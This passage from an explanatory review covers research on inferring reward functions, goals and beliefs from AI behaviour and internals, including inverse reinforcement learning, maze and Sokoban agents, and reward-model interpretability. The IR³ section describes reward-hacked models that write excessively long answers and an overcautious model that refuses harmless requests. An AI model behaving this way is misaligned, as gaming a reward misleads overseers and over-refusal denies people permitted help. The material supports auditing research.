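| Fixed rule: "go to the kitchen" | 0 | 0 | Kitchen |

Someone who wants to help the robot should let it into the kitchen if the rational reading is right, and keep it out if the anti-rational reading is right. If the robot is following a fixed rule, it doesn't matter what they do.

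Watching the robot in more buildings doesn't help this time, because all three explanations can fit whatever it does. If it goes straight to the table when the far door is locked, the rational reading gives that move the higher reward, the anti-rational reading gives it the lower one, and the fixed rule gains a clause about locked doors. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the complete policy and can predict every action, yet the reward function is still undetermined. So successful prediction, which is a good test of many claims about a system, can't by itself show that someone has found its reward function.

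The difference would matter if developers made the system a better planner. If they replaced an anti-rational planner with a rational one and kept the same reward function, the robot would start avoiding the kitchen. An observer who had assumed the planner was already rational would have expected no change.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough to infer a reward function from behaviour. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

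Suppose the shortest program for the robot's policy is 1,000 bits long. A planner and reward function that together generate the policy can't be much shorter than that, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. The fixed-rule reading is hardly any longer, since it needs only the 1,000 bits, a few more for "ignore the reward", and a reward function that is always 0. The other two rows of the table are nearly as short, because a short program can convert the policy into a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does, so all three readings are close to the minimum length.

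The anti-rational trick also works on the true reward function and planner, whatever they are, because negating both leaves the policy unchanged. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program, so simplicity barely distinguishes the true reward function from its opposite.

These results hold for any programming language that can express such basic operations briefly. One could invent a language in which the right answer is the shortest program, but only by knowing the answer first. Counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem either.

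Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find sensible is more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible account of a person has to state how strong each bias is, including why irrelevant numbers seem to distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The conjecture seems weaker for AI systems. If a machine really did contain a compact reward function and a compact planner, the sensible explanation might be as short as any other, but negating both the reward function and the planner would give an equally short explanation of the same behaviour.

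### Normative assumptions

People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes constantly, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. These *normative assumptions* are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Davidson's principle of charity is one example. Such assumptions aren't entirely universal, since psychologists have found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

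Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes *noisy rationality*, meaning that an agent chooses better options more often but not always. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. With β = 1 and the values of 4.5 and 2 from the first example, the robot would go through the kitchen about 92% of the time. Assuming that β is positive rules out the anti-rational reading. How often the agent chooses each option also gives some idea of how strongly it prefers one, but an observer can't distinguish a reliable agent with weak preferences from an unreliable one with strong preferences.

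If we assume noisy rationality, we treat mistakes as random, so someone who reliably overeats because the food is in front of them appears to want to overeat. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider this assumption too strong, and an assumption of simplicity too weak. They hope that some small set of assumptions in between would be enough, but they don't have one.

### What access to the internals adds

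An appendix to their paper describes a poker hand in which Alice has a full house and loses only if Bob holds both of the remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which is consistent with two exactly opposite reward functions. She may want to win Bob's money and have judged her chances from the cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will.

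Alice's algorithm might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above one half, or estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below one half. Someone reading the algorithm could tell which it was only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" really stands for her chance of winning. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that nothing in the brain comes with a label. Nothing in a neural network does either. Probes and steering can provide evidence about what an internal number stands for, but researchers can sometimes find several rival explanations of the same network.

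Still, the prospects look better for AI systems than for people. Developers usually have the reward function they used in training, so they can check whether an internal quantity rises when more reward is coming. They can also raise that quantity artificially and see whether the system becomes more likely to choose the corresponding option. A system that followed a fixed rule wouldn't respond. If the quantity both tracks reward and makes the system favour whatever raises it, it is reasonable to call it a value estimate and reject the anti-rational reading. That is still a normative assumption, but a much more modest one than a complete theory of human bias.

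### Reconstructing the rewards of language models

Most attempts to apply inverse reinforcement learning to language models have used only the models' outputs. Researchers collect answers from a model before and after reinforcement learning and look for a reward function that accounts for the change. They usually choose the training reward themselves, so they can check the inferred reward against it.

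In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million weights, to write less toxic text, with rewards from a toxicity classifier. They then fitted a new reward function, a weighted sum of the base model's activations, so that it scored the trained model's text above toxic text from the base model by a margin. This method descends from Ng and Russell's heuristic. On held-out sentences, the reconstructed reward separated toxic from non-toxic text with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

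The team also used the reconstructed reward to train fresh copies of both models. For the smaller model, the rate of toxic continuations was 12.4% before reinforcement learning, 6.7% after training on the original reward and 6.2% after training on the reconstruction. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. The original reward hardly changed the larger model's rate, so the reconstruction's similar result isn't very impressive.

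The old ambiguity also appeared in these experiments. Among 60 reward functions saved during the fitting, eight did similarly well at classifying text but gave quite different scores. Some mostly penalised toxic sentences, and others mostly rewarded clean ones. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this a strength, because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. That is fair if the developer wants a reward to train on, but an auditor who wants to know which reward trained the model is left with eight candidates and no way to choose between them. The method recovered a good toxicity detector and, at least for the smaller model, a workable substitute for the training reward. The experiments didn't test whether either model had the goal of avoiding toxicity.

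### A spread of rewards

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) addresses the ambiguity by reporting a probability distribution over reward functions. The method starts with a broad distribution over the weights of a linear reward function and narrows it by Bayes' rule as it compares pairs of outputs, one from the trained model and one from the baseline. It processes the data in five rounds, each starting from the previous round's result. The paper tests the method on seven models from the Pythia, SmolLM and Llama families, the largest with 8 billion parameters.

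On the toxicity task, the average reward function in the final distribution identified the trained model's output in 75% of pairs for a Llama model with 1 billion weights and 77% for one with 8 billion. On a helpfulness task, the figure was about 73% for both models.

Bou and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity by the logarithm of the distribution's volume. For the 1-billion-parameter model, it was −196 when they fitted the reward in one round and −897 when they used five. The measure adds up contributions from every weight, so a drop this large can come from a small narrowing in each. Accuracy on pairs was 76% with one round and 75% with five, so the extra rounds greatly reduced the measured ambiguity without improving performance on this task.

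The retraining experiment is better evidence that the extra rounds helped. A model trained on the first round's reward learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments like "Edit. And". Rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. Uncertainty about the reward also helped identify outputs affected by irrelevant keywords that the researchers had planted in some prompts. It achieved an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. An ordinary toxicity classifier scored below 0.6.

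So the Auditor recovered a reward that can stand in for the training reward on these tasks, along with some indication of where it is unreliable. Bou and colleagues overstate this when they describe it as verifying what language models are really trying to achieve. The method assumes noisy rationality, and its distribution covers only linear reward functions over fixed features. Narrowing that distribution can't rule out the alternatives that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because it never included them.

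### Looking for reward hacking in the reconstruction

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from a formula for the policy that training on human preferences would ideally produce. If training maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting from the baseline, then

reward = β × log(probability after training / probability before) + a constant for each prompt

where β is now the strength of the penalty. If training makes one answer four times as likely and another twice as likely, the first must have earned more reward, by β × log 2, or about 0.69β. The constant cancels when one compares answers to the same prompt. It also means that the outputs can't reveal how rewards compared across different prompts.

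The researchers trained a separate network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set that also contained four baseline answers. They tested this on Llama-2-7B with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards, where 1 would mean identical rankings, ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. The researchers then trained new models on the reconstructed rewards and asked GPT-4 to compare their answers with those of the original trained models. The new models won 46% to 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the answers were equally good.

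Next they used a sparse autoencoder to break the reconstructed reward into features, and looked for those that contributed unusually strongly to the scores of known reward hacks. For a model that had learned to write at excessive length, they found 22 such features, such as restating points and adding unnecessary caveats. For an overcautious model, they found 19, including stock refusals and hedging. Scores based on these features separated hacked from ordinary answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the reward used to train the models. Penalising the features in further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23% to 8%.

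This comes closer to the training reward than any of the other studies, though Beigi and colleagues say they do not need to recover it exactly, only to find an objective that explains how the model's behaviour changed. However, the features are part of the reconstructed reward, and the language model may contain nothing that corresponds to them. The diagnosis also needs perhaps 100 to 500 examples already labelled as hacking, which limits its use against hacks that nobody has anticipated.

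### Using a theory of human speakers

Another approach starts with a short list of things a speaker might value. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) borrows a psychological theory of polite speech. For example, someone bakes a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks a speaker how it tasted. The speaker can choose among eight replies, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". According to the theory, the speaker gives some weight to being informative, to making the baker feel good, and to how the speaker comes across. The weighted totals determine how likely each reply is, through the same exponential formula as in noisy rationality.

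The researchers fitted these weights to answers from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, and to versions of Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters at successive stages of training. On held-out data, the fitted weights had an average squared error of 0.03, against 0.06 for weights chosen at random, which is a low bar. A more convincing result is that the weights moved in the right direction when the researchers told the models what to aim for. Models instructed to be informative gave more weight to information, and shifted further than people given the same instruction. Models instructed to make someone feel good put a lot of weight on seeming kind and little on actually informing or pleasing the listener, a pattern that Murthy and colleagues had predicted for flattery.

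In the open models, most of the change came in the first quarter of training. The base model seemed to matter more than the preference data. Qwen stayed more focused on information than Llama whichever dataset the team used. This suggests that an auditor who knew only the training reward would miss part of what determines a model's behaviour.

The weights are easy to understand because the theory fixed their meanings in advance. They summarize how a model trades off honesty and kindness in one kind of situation, but they are not the training reward and do not prove that the model has a goal. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that the values on their list, which psychologists chose to describe people, may not be the ones that best describe language models.

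## Small models in which the right answer is known

A researcher who claims to have read a large language model's forecast usually has nothing to check the reading against, because nobody knows what the model's internal state should be. In small experiments, researchers can define the hidden process that generates the data, or choose a game with simple rules, and work out the correct reading before they look inside the network.

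### Updating a belief

Suppose a machine has two hidden settings, X and Y. It prints the letter *a* 80% of the time in setting X and 20% of the time in setting Y, and otherwise prints *b*. An observer who knows this but has seen no output gives each setting a probability of 0.5.

The machine prints a. Using Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies each setting's probability by its chance of printing a, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for X and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for Y. The observer then divides both by their total of 0.5 and gets 0.8 for X and 0.2 for Y.

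The setting may also change between letters. If the machine keeps its setting with probability 0.9, the probability of X before the next letter is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the probability of Y is 0.26. Another a would raise the probability of X to about 0.92, while a b would lower it to about 0.42.

One number is enough to describe this belief, so we can picture it as a point on a line between certainty about X and certainty about Y. With three hidden states, the belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state.

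### A fractal in the residual stream

In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on the output of Mess3, a process with three hidden states that produces the letters A, B and C. An ideal observer's belief about the hidden state can be represented as a point in a triangle, and each letter moves that belief to another point. The points reached through all possible sequences of letters form a fractal, a pattern whose parts resemble the whole. The transformer learned to predict the next letter from strings of letters alone, without access to the hidden states or the fractal.

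The team then fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the transformer's final residual stream to the ideal observer's belief. Using this map, they found a plane in the 64-dimensional space in which the activations formed the predicted fractal.

A fit with 64 numbers to work with could produce a shape by chance, so the team tested the result in two ways. When they fitted the map on 20% of the data, the fractal still appeared in the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs, so that each activation was paired with the wrong belief, the fit put every point near the centre of the triangle. The pattern also emerged gradually during training.

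In Mess3, observers with different beliefs also make different forecasts of the next letter, so the map might only be recovering the transformer's output. The team therefore tried a process called RRXOR, which generates two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer of this process can be in 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same forecast for the next bit. The transformer still represented these states differently. Distances between its representations matched distances between the ideal beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next-bit forecasts much less well (0.31). However, no single layer contained the whole pattern, so the team had to combine activations from all the layers to recover it.

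So the network contains the beliefs in a form that someone with the right theory can read. The team didn't edit the beliefs to see whether the predictions changed, so these experiments don't show whether the network uses them. It also didn't have to store them this way. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

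### From toy strings to ordinary-looking text

Later work extended the result to other networks and more complicated data. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, found belief geometries in older recurrent networks as well as in transformers. For some processes, the networks' representations used the mathematics of quantum states and needed far fewer dimensions than an ordinary list of probabilities, so a researcher searching only for such a list would be looking for the wrong object.

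Real networks can also depart from the ideal observer. An ideal observer updates after each letter, but a transformer processes all earlier positions in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found that transformers form intermediate fractals related to the ideal one but distinct from it, and they could explain the difference from the transformer's design. Without that explanation, a researcher might have taken the mismatch as evidence that the layers containing these fractals weren't tracking beliefs.

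Ordinary text depends on many hidden conditions at once, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of conditions. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined the outputs of five hidden processes into a single stream of 432 different tokens. Each process has a state made of three numbers, any two of which determine the third. Tracking the five separately therefore takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

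The trained transformer used about 10 dimensions and represented the five processes in subspaces at right angles to one another. This is encouraging for interpreting large models, because five small representations are much easier to understand than one large one. But the team also tested processes that depended on each other, so that tracking them separately lost information. Transformers still represented them separately at first and added dimensions only gradually. A set of separate beliefs may therefore be an accurate reading of a network that hasn't learned how the processes are connected.

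A follow-up post, *the geometry of nonergodic composition*, covers data drawn from several sources, like the training data of language models. A model reading such data has to infer both which source produced it and that source's hidden state. The researchers predicted the combined geometry and then found it in a transformer.

All these experiments used artificial strings, but Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, hid an artificial variable in ordinary-looking prose. Google's Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it, at every token, along one of eight directions from a sparse autoencoder. The directions formed a ring, and at each new token the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 or moved to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on the text alone.

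Jerpelea could use the rules of the ring and Gemma's word probabilities under each direction to calculate exactly what an ideal observer would believe. A linear map from the new model's activations accounted for 49% of the variation in those beliefs. The direction the map rated most probable was the active one for 57.7% of tokens, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing.

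Most of this success doesn't depend on the ring. Jerpelea trained a control model on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, and a map from its activations got 52% on the same documents. Both models could apparently identify the active direction from recent words. The remaining difference seems to come from information about which directions are neighbours, because it disappeared on tokens before the first switch, where that information doesn't help. Jerpelea ran no interventions, so the results are evidence that the model represents this information but don't show whether it uses it.

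Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied existing language models in *The Shape of Beliefs*. When a model read a list of numbers drawn at random from a bell curve, it tracked the curve's mean and spread and adapted when they changed. These models are closer to the systems people use, but the experimenters still knew the right answer because they chose the curve.

### Redirecting a maze-solving network

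Alex Turner, who argued that reward is not the optimization target, also supervised a study of what one reward-trained network pursues. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network with 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes, with a reward of 10 for reaching it. During training the cheese was always in the top right of the maze, so heading for the cheese and heading for the corner earned the same reward.

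When the team put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the corner. The team could predict which it would do from three distances in the maze with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict its choice even after they accounted for the number of steps, so the network seems to respond to cheese that is close in a straight line, even if the path to it is long.

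Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers whose positions correspond to places in the maze. The team looked at these grids directly, without training a probe, and found eleven in which the high values moved with the cheese.

To test this interpretation, they replaced the eleven channels with activations from another maze and checked the network's preferred move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore seem to carry mainly the location of the cheese, plus something that nobody has identified.

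Setting just one of 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the network to the corresponding place in the maze, as if the cheese were there. The team measured this effect by taking the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct route to the chosen square. In small mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the team didn't find. The edits worked poorly for squares far from the usual route to the corner.

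Some results remain puzzling. The team calculated a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the network less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the network to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the network away.

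Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representations of a goal. But the network may instead have a fixed tendency to approach cheese, and the edits may have changed only its information about where the cheese is. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which fits the second explanation at least as well. Chalmers's problem of telling a desire from a belief therefore arises even when every activation in a network can be inspected. Researchers can redirect the network without solving this problem, but they need to solve it to identify the network's goal.

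### Reading a plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays the game well. The agent's designers gave it no component for simulating the future, so it was unclear whether it planned or had only learned a large collection of good habits.

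The team guessed that a planning agent would represent two facts about every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. These facts depend on the agent's later moves, so a probe that recovers them is recovering a prediction. For each square, the probe received only the 32 numbers stored at the matching position in one layer. It did far better than a probe that received the same square of the raw board, which suggests that the agent, not the probe, had worked out the answers.

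The team drew the probe's answers on the board as arrows, which mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In several examples, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and the agent replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. When the team made the agent wait five steps before moving, the probes' forecasts of its later moves became more accurate.

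The researchers then tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar size. The table gives the success rates for levels where the agent could choose its own route and for levels where it could choose where to push a box.

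| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is among the strongest evidence of its kind. The probes predict moves the agent hasn't made yet, and changing the representations they read changes those moves in the intended way. The representations also appeared in training around the time the agent began to benefit from extra time to think.

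Between a fifth and almost half of the box interventions failed. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes from examples in which it dropped a bad route, but the team didn't isolate the computation that rejects bad routes. The arrows show where the agent expects to go but not how much reward it expects there, so they represent a predictive state rather than a value estimate. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a few related cases, including a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

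### Predicting well without the law

A network can make excellent predictions without having learned the law behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

Under Newton's law, the gravitational force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The team trained the model further to output this force, giving it the true values for 1% of the points on orbits in our solar system, but its answers for the other points were poor. They then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and searched for the formula that best described its answers. The search produced a different formula for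 each of five samples. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they gave a simple model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit when its sun is far heavier, so representing that mass would have done little to improve the network's predictions. But the team also trained a model on pairs of bodies whose masses came from the same range, and its answers fitted another wrong formula, in which force falls exponentially with distance.

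The orbit model is one case of a more general test, in which researchers train copies of a pretrained network on many small datasets whose labels depend only on the true state, such as the position on an Othello board. A network that has organised its knowledge around the board should give the same label to two games that reach the same position, and often different labels to games that reach different ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike and 0.62 for telling different positions apart, although its preferred next move was legal 99.9% of the time. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

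This seems to conflict with the earlier work on Othello-GPT, which used probes and edits to show that the network represents the board and uses it to choose moves. I think both results can be right. Vafa and colleagues test what the network relies on when it learns something new from a hundred examples. When they trained networks to output the board, the incorrect boards the networks produced often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the correct ones. The networks may therefore have been grouping positions by which moves are legal next, which is coarser than grouping them by true predictive states.

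Despite the test result, these networks may still encode useful information about the board. With more training data, the pretrained transformer identified which colour had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. But if several summaries of the game can be read from the activations, a successful probe for one doesn't show which the network will rely on in a new task.

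Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a list of planetary positions with ten force values and asked them to fill in the remaining values. The prompt didn't say that the values were forces. Most of the answers were poor, but the test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have come out since.

### Many explanations of one network

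Behaviour alone can't single out a reward function. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether complete access to a network can single out an explanation of how it works. They used networks small enough to check the possibilities exhaustively.

Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. It could build XOR from simpler steps in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". A full explanation has to specify which steps the network uses and which neurons carry them out.

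Some researchers start with the neurons. They look for a part of the network that can do the task on its own, called a circuit, and then work out what each neuron in it does. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for neurons that match its steps. A match is perfect if changing the neurons always has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step in the algorithm. One team tried two algorithms and found both matched the network perfectly, with 159 matches in all.

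The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the team started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. They also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations, which doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what the network computes. XOR also has just four possible inputs, so rival explanations have few chances to make different predictions. When the team trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, although it stopped falling significantly after four functions. Language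 models use the same weights for a vast number of tasks, which might reduce the ambiguity further, but nobody has shown that it does.

Still, two different algorithms passed a demanding intervention test on the same network. Steering and ablation can rule out many bad explanations, but they may leave more than one. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't show which algorithm was right either, just as it didn't identify the right planner and reward in Armstrong and Mindermann's work.

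Méloux and colleagues suggest that this might not matter if the explanations are good enough to predict and control the network. I find that persuasive for prediction, but it is less reassuring for an auditor who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour. If several circuits can each produce that behaviour, disabling the one in the explanation may leave the others working.

### Searching without an answer key

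Known answers are most useful for catching methods that don't work. If a method can't find a belief that a researcher put in a small model, there is little reason to trust it on a large one. A method that passes this test may still fail elsewhere, as one search for belief states in ordinary text shows.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) describes a search method that groups related autoencoder features. It then checks whether the activations in each group form a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, as beliefs about a few hidden states would. In a small transformer trained on five known processes, the method found all five without prior information about them, with an average R² of 0.61. Levinson then applied it to Gemma-2-9B, a much larger model trained on ordinary text.

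A triangle alone proves little, because features that respond to different kinds of text can also form one. So Levinson checked whether a point's position in the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Five of thirteen promising groups of features passed in at least one region of the shape, and none of three groups of random features did.

Only one group also had encouraging steering results. Its corners seemed to correspond to text in the third, first and second person. When Levinson steered the model towards a corner, another model judged whether the new text matched it. The group scored 0.42 out of 1, compared with 0.15 to 0.36 for random groups. But it predicted tokens better than its best single feature only near the corners, where an observer would be almost certain. It did worse in the middle, where an observer would be unsure and a belief state should be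 most useful. Nobody could say clearly what the corners meant in the group with the strongest predictions.

Levinson doesn't claim to have confirmed that any of these are belief states. Shai and colleagues could calculate the correct belief after every letter for Mess3, but no dataset gives the correct belief after every word of an ordinary document about, say, who is speaking.

This is harder in larger models. Shai and colleagues point out that an exact belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a language model would have to compress it, and nobody yet knows what information would be lost. The game studies were also easier in ways that don't carry over to language. In Sokoban, each square of the board has its own place in the network, and the rules suggest what a plan should contain. A language model has no such grid, and researchers can't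 list in advance all the goals it might pursue.

One compromise is to plant a known answer in an otherwise realistic model, as Jerpelea did. Jerpelea averaged the model's activations for each of the eight hidden directions, using only text from before the first switch, to see whether the averages formed a ring. They didn't form one in the two dimensions where they varied most. A ring did appear elsewhere, and the correct order fitted it better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. But Jerpelea had to know that there were eight directions, and which one was active at every token, to find it.

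## Measuring reward and value signals inside language models

A reward model outputs the reward as a single number. A language model trained on those scores has no such output, so researchers have to search its activations for anything that behaves like a forecast of reward.

### How a reward model learns to score

Developers usually make a reward model by taking a language model and replacing the part that outputs token probabilities with a part that outputs one number. This new part multiplies each entry of the final activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. To train it on people's preferences, they use the *Bradley–Terry* formula, which converts two scores into a predicted preference:

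probability that people prefer A to B = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the formula gives a probability of σ(2), or about 0.88, that people prefer A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the choice people actually made. It is about 0.13 if they preferred A and 2.13 if they preferred B, so training pushes the scores apart in the first case and reverses them in the second. Scores of 103 and 101 would give exactly the same losses. A single score therefore means nothing until one compares it with the score of another reply to the same prompt.

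The preference data don't determine what the network will learn from them. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary reward models with "implicit" ones, which score a reply by how much more probable training has made it (the formula behind the IR³ method). Both kinds were trained from the same language models with the same data and loss. The implicit ones relied more on the exact words of a reply and usually did worse on paraphrased or translated replies, although they did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. Someone who had read all the training preferences would therefore still have to examine the network to find out what it rewards.

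### Tracing a score to features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM whose score is a weighted sum of autoencoder features. They trained the autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of Llama-3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using only the last token of each sentence so that the features would describe whole sentences. For the larger model, the autoencoder has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active at once. The team then discarded the later layers, gave each feature one adjustable weight, and trained the result on about 80,000 preference pairs. Anyone can calculate how much a feature contributed to a score by multiplying its strength by its weight.

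Although the arithmetic is exact, the meaning of each feature is a guess by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which wrote the descriptions after reading passages that activated the feature. It described one feature with a positive weight as technical and analytical content, such as calculations and programming, and another as ethical considerations, such as privacy and respect. Two of the three sample passages for the calculation feature present a final answer in a box, the usual format for mathematics problems. The positive weight shows that such text raises the score, but not that the reward model checks the calculation.

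Zhang and colleagues also changed the weights of some safety-related features. Scores on the targeted data shifted as intended, and scores on the original data hardly changed. SARM also outperformed conventional reward models on a standard benchmark, so making its scores readable didn't make them less accurate. But SARM is a new reward model built to be readable, and researchers can't use it to explain the scores of the reward models that developers already use.

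Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, began with reward models of the ordinary kind. They trained two small ones on about 102,000 preference pairs from safety datasets, and then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the activations three-quarters of the way through. To find the features that matter for safety, they added up how strongly each one responded to the replies that people chose (h⁺) and to those they rejected (h⁻), and calculated

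s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. Suppose C is 10. A feature with totals of 30 and 10 gets a score of 20/50 = 0.4. A feature with totals of 1 and 0 gets only 1/11, or about 0.09, even though it never responded to a rejected reply. The constant keeps rarely active features from reaching the top of the list by luck.

GPT-4o then rated how relevant the top features were to safety, and the team kept the 32 with the highest rating. On a random sample of 500 features, GPT-4o agreed exactly with human annotators more than 80% of the time. However, its descriptions of features can be imprecise. It described the top feature as content that engages in or promotes harm, but the feature's score is 0.59, and under the formula a positive score means the feature is more active in the replies people preferred. Refusals often mention the harmful thing being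 refused, so the feature may respond to harm as a topic, whether or not the reply promotes it.

Shi and colleagues tested the features by using them to score every preference pair by how strongly it favoured the safe reply. They reversed the labels of a small share of the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models on the altered data. Performance fell sharply on safety but hardly changed on ordinary chat. Deleting the lowest-scoring pairs instead improved performance on safety. The features therefore pick out examples from which a reward model learns about safety. But because the experiment altered the data and not the features, it doesn't show that a reward model computes its scores from those 32 features. The team compared their method with choosing pairs at random and choosing them by the gap between the two replies' rewards, and a simple probe might have been a stronger baseline.

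### Scoring every one-word answer

Researchers can also learn about a reward model from its scores alone. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Christian, Kirk and colleagues used ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Llama 3 each scored about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Gemma 2 about 256,000.

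Two reward models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The one built on Gemma put "LOVE" and "felicity" at the top, and violent words and slurs at the bottom. The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highly and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. Its second-lowest score went to "homosexuals", below "jihadists". The team suspects that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe replies that people rejected, and that the reward models therefore learned to penalise the words themselves.

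The rankings of the ten models were most alike when the models had similar positions on a public leaderboard, but the base model also made a difference. Christian and colleagues conclude that reward models inherit some biases from the language models they are built on. One of these may be a preference for common words. When the question asked for the best thing ever, all ten models gave higher scores to more common words, but this could be because positive words are common. After the team allowed for that, the effect remained in only two models for this question, but in eight when the question asked for the worst thing ever.

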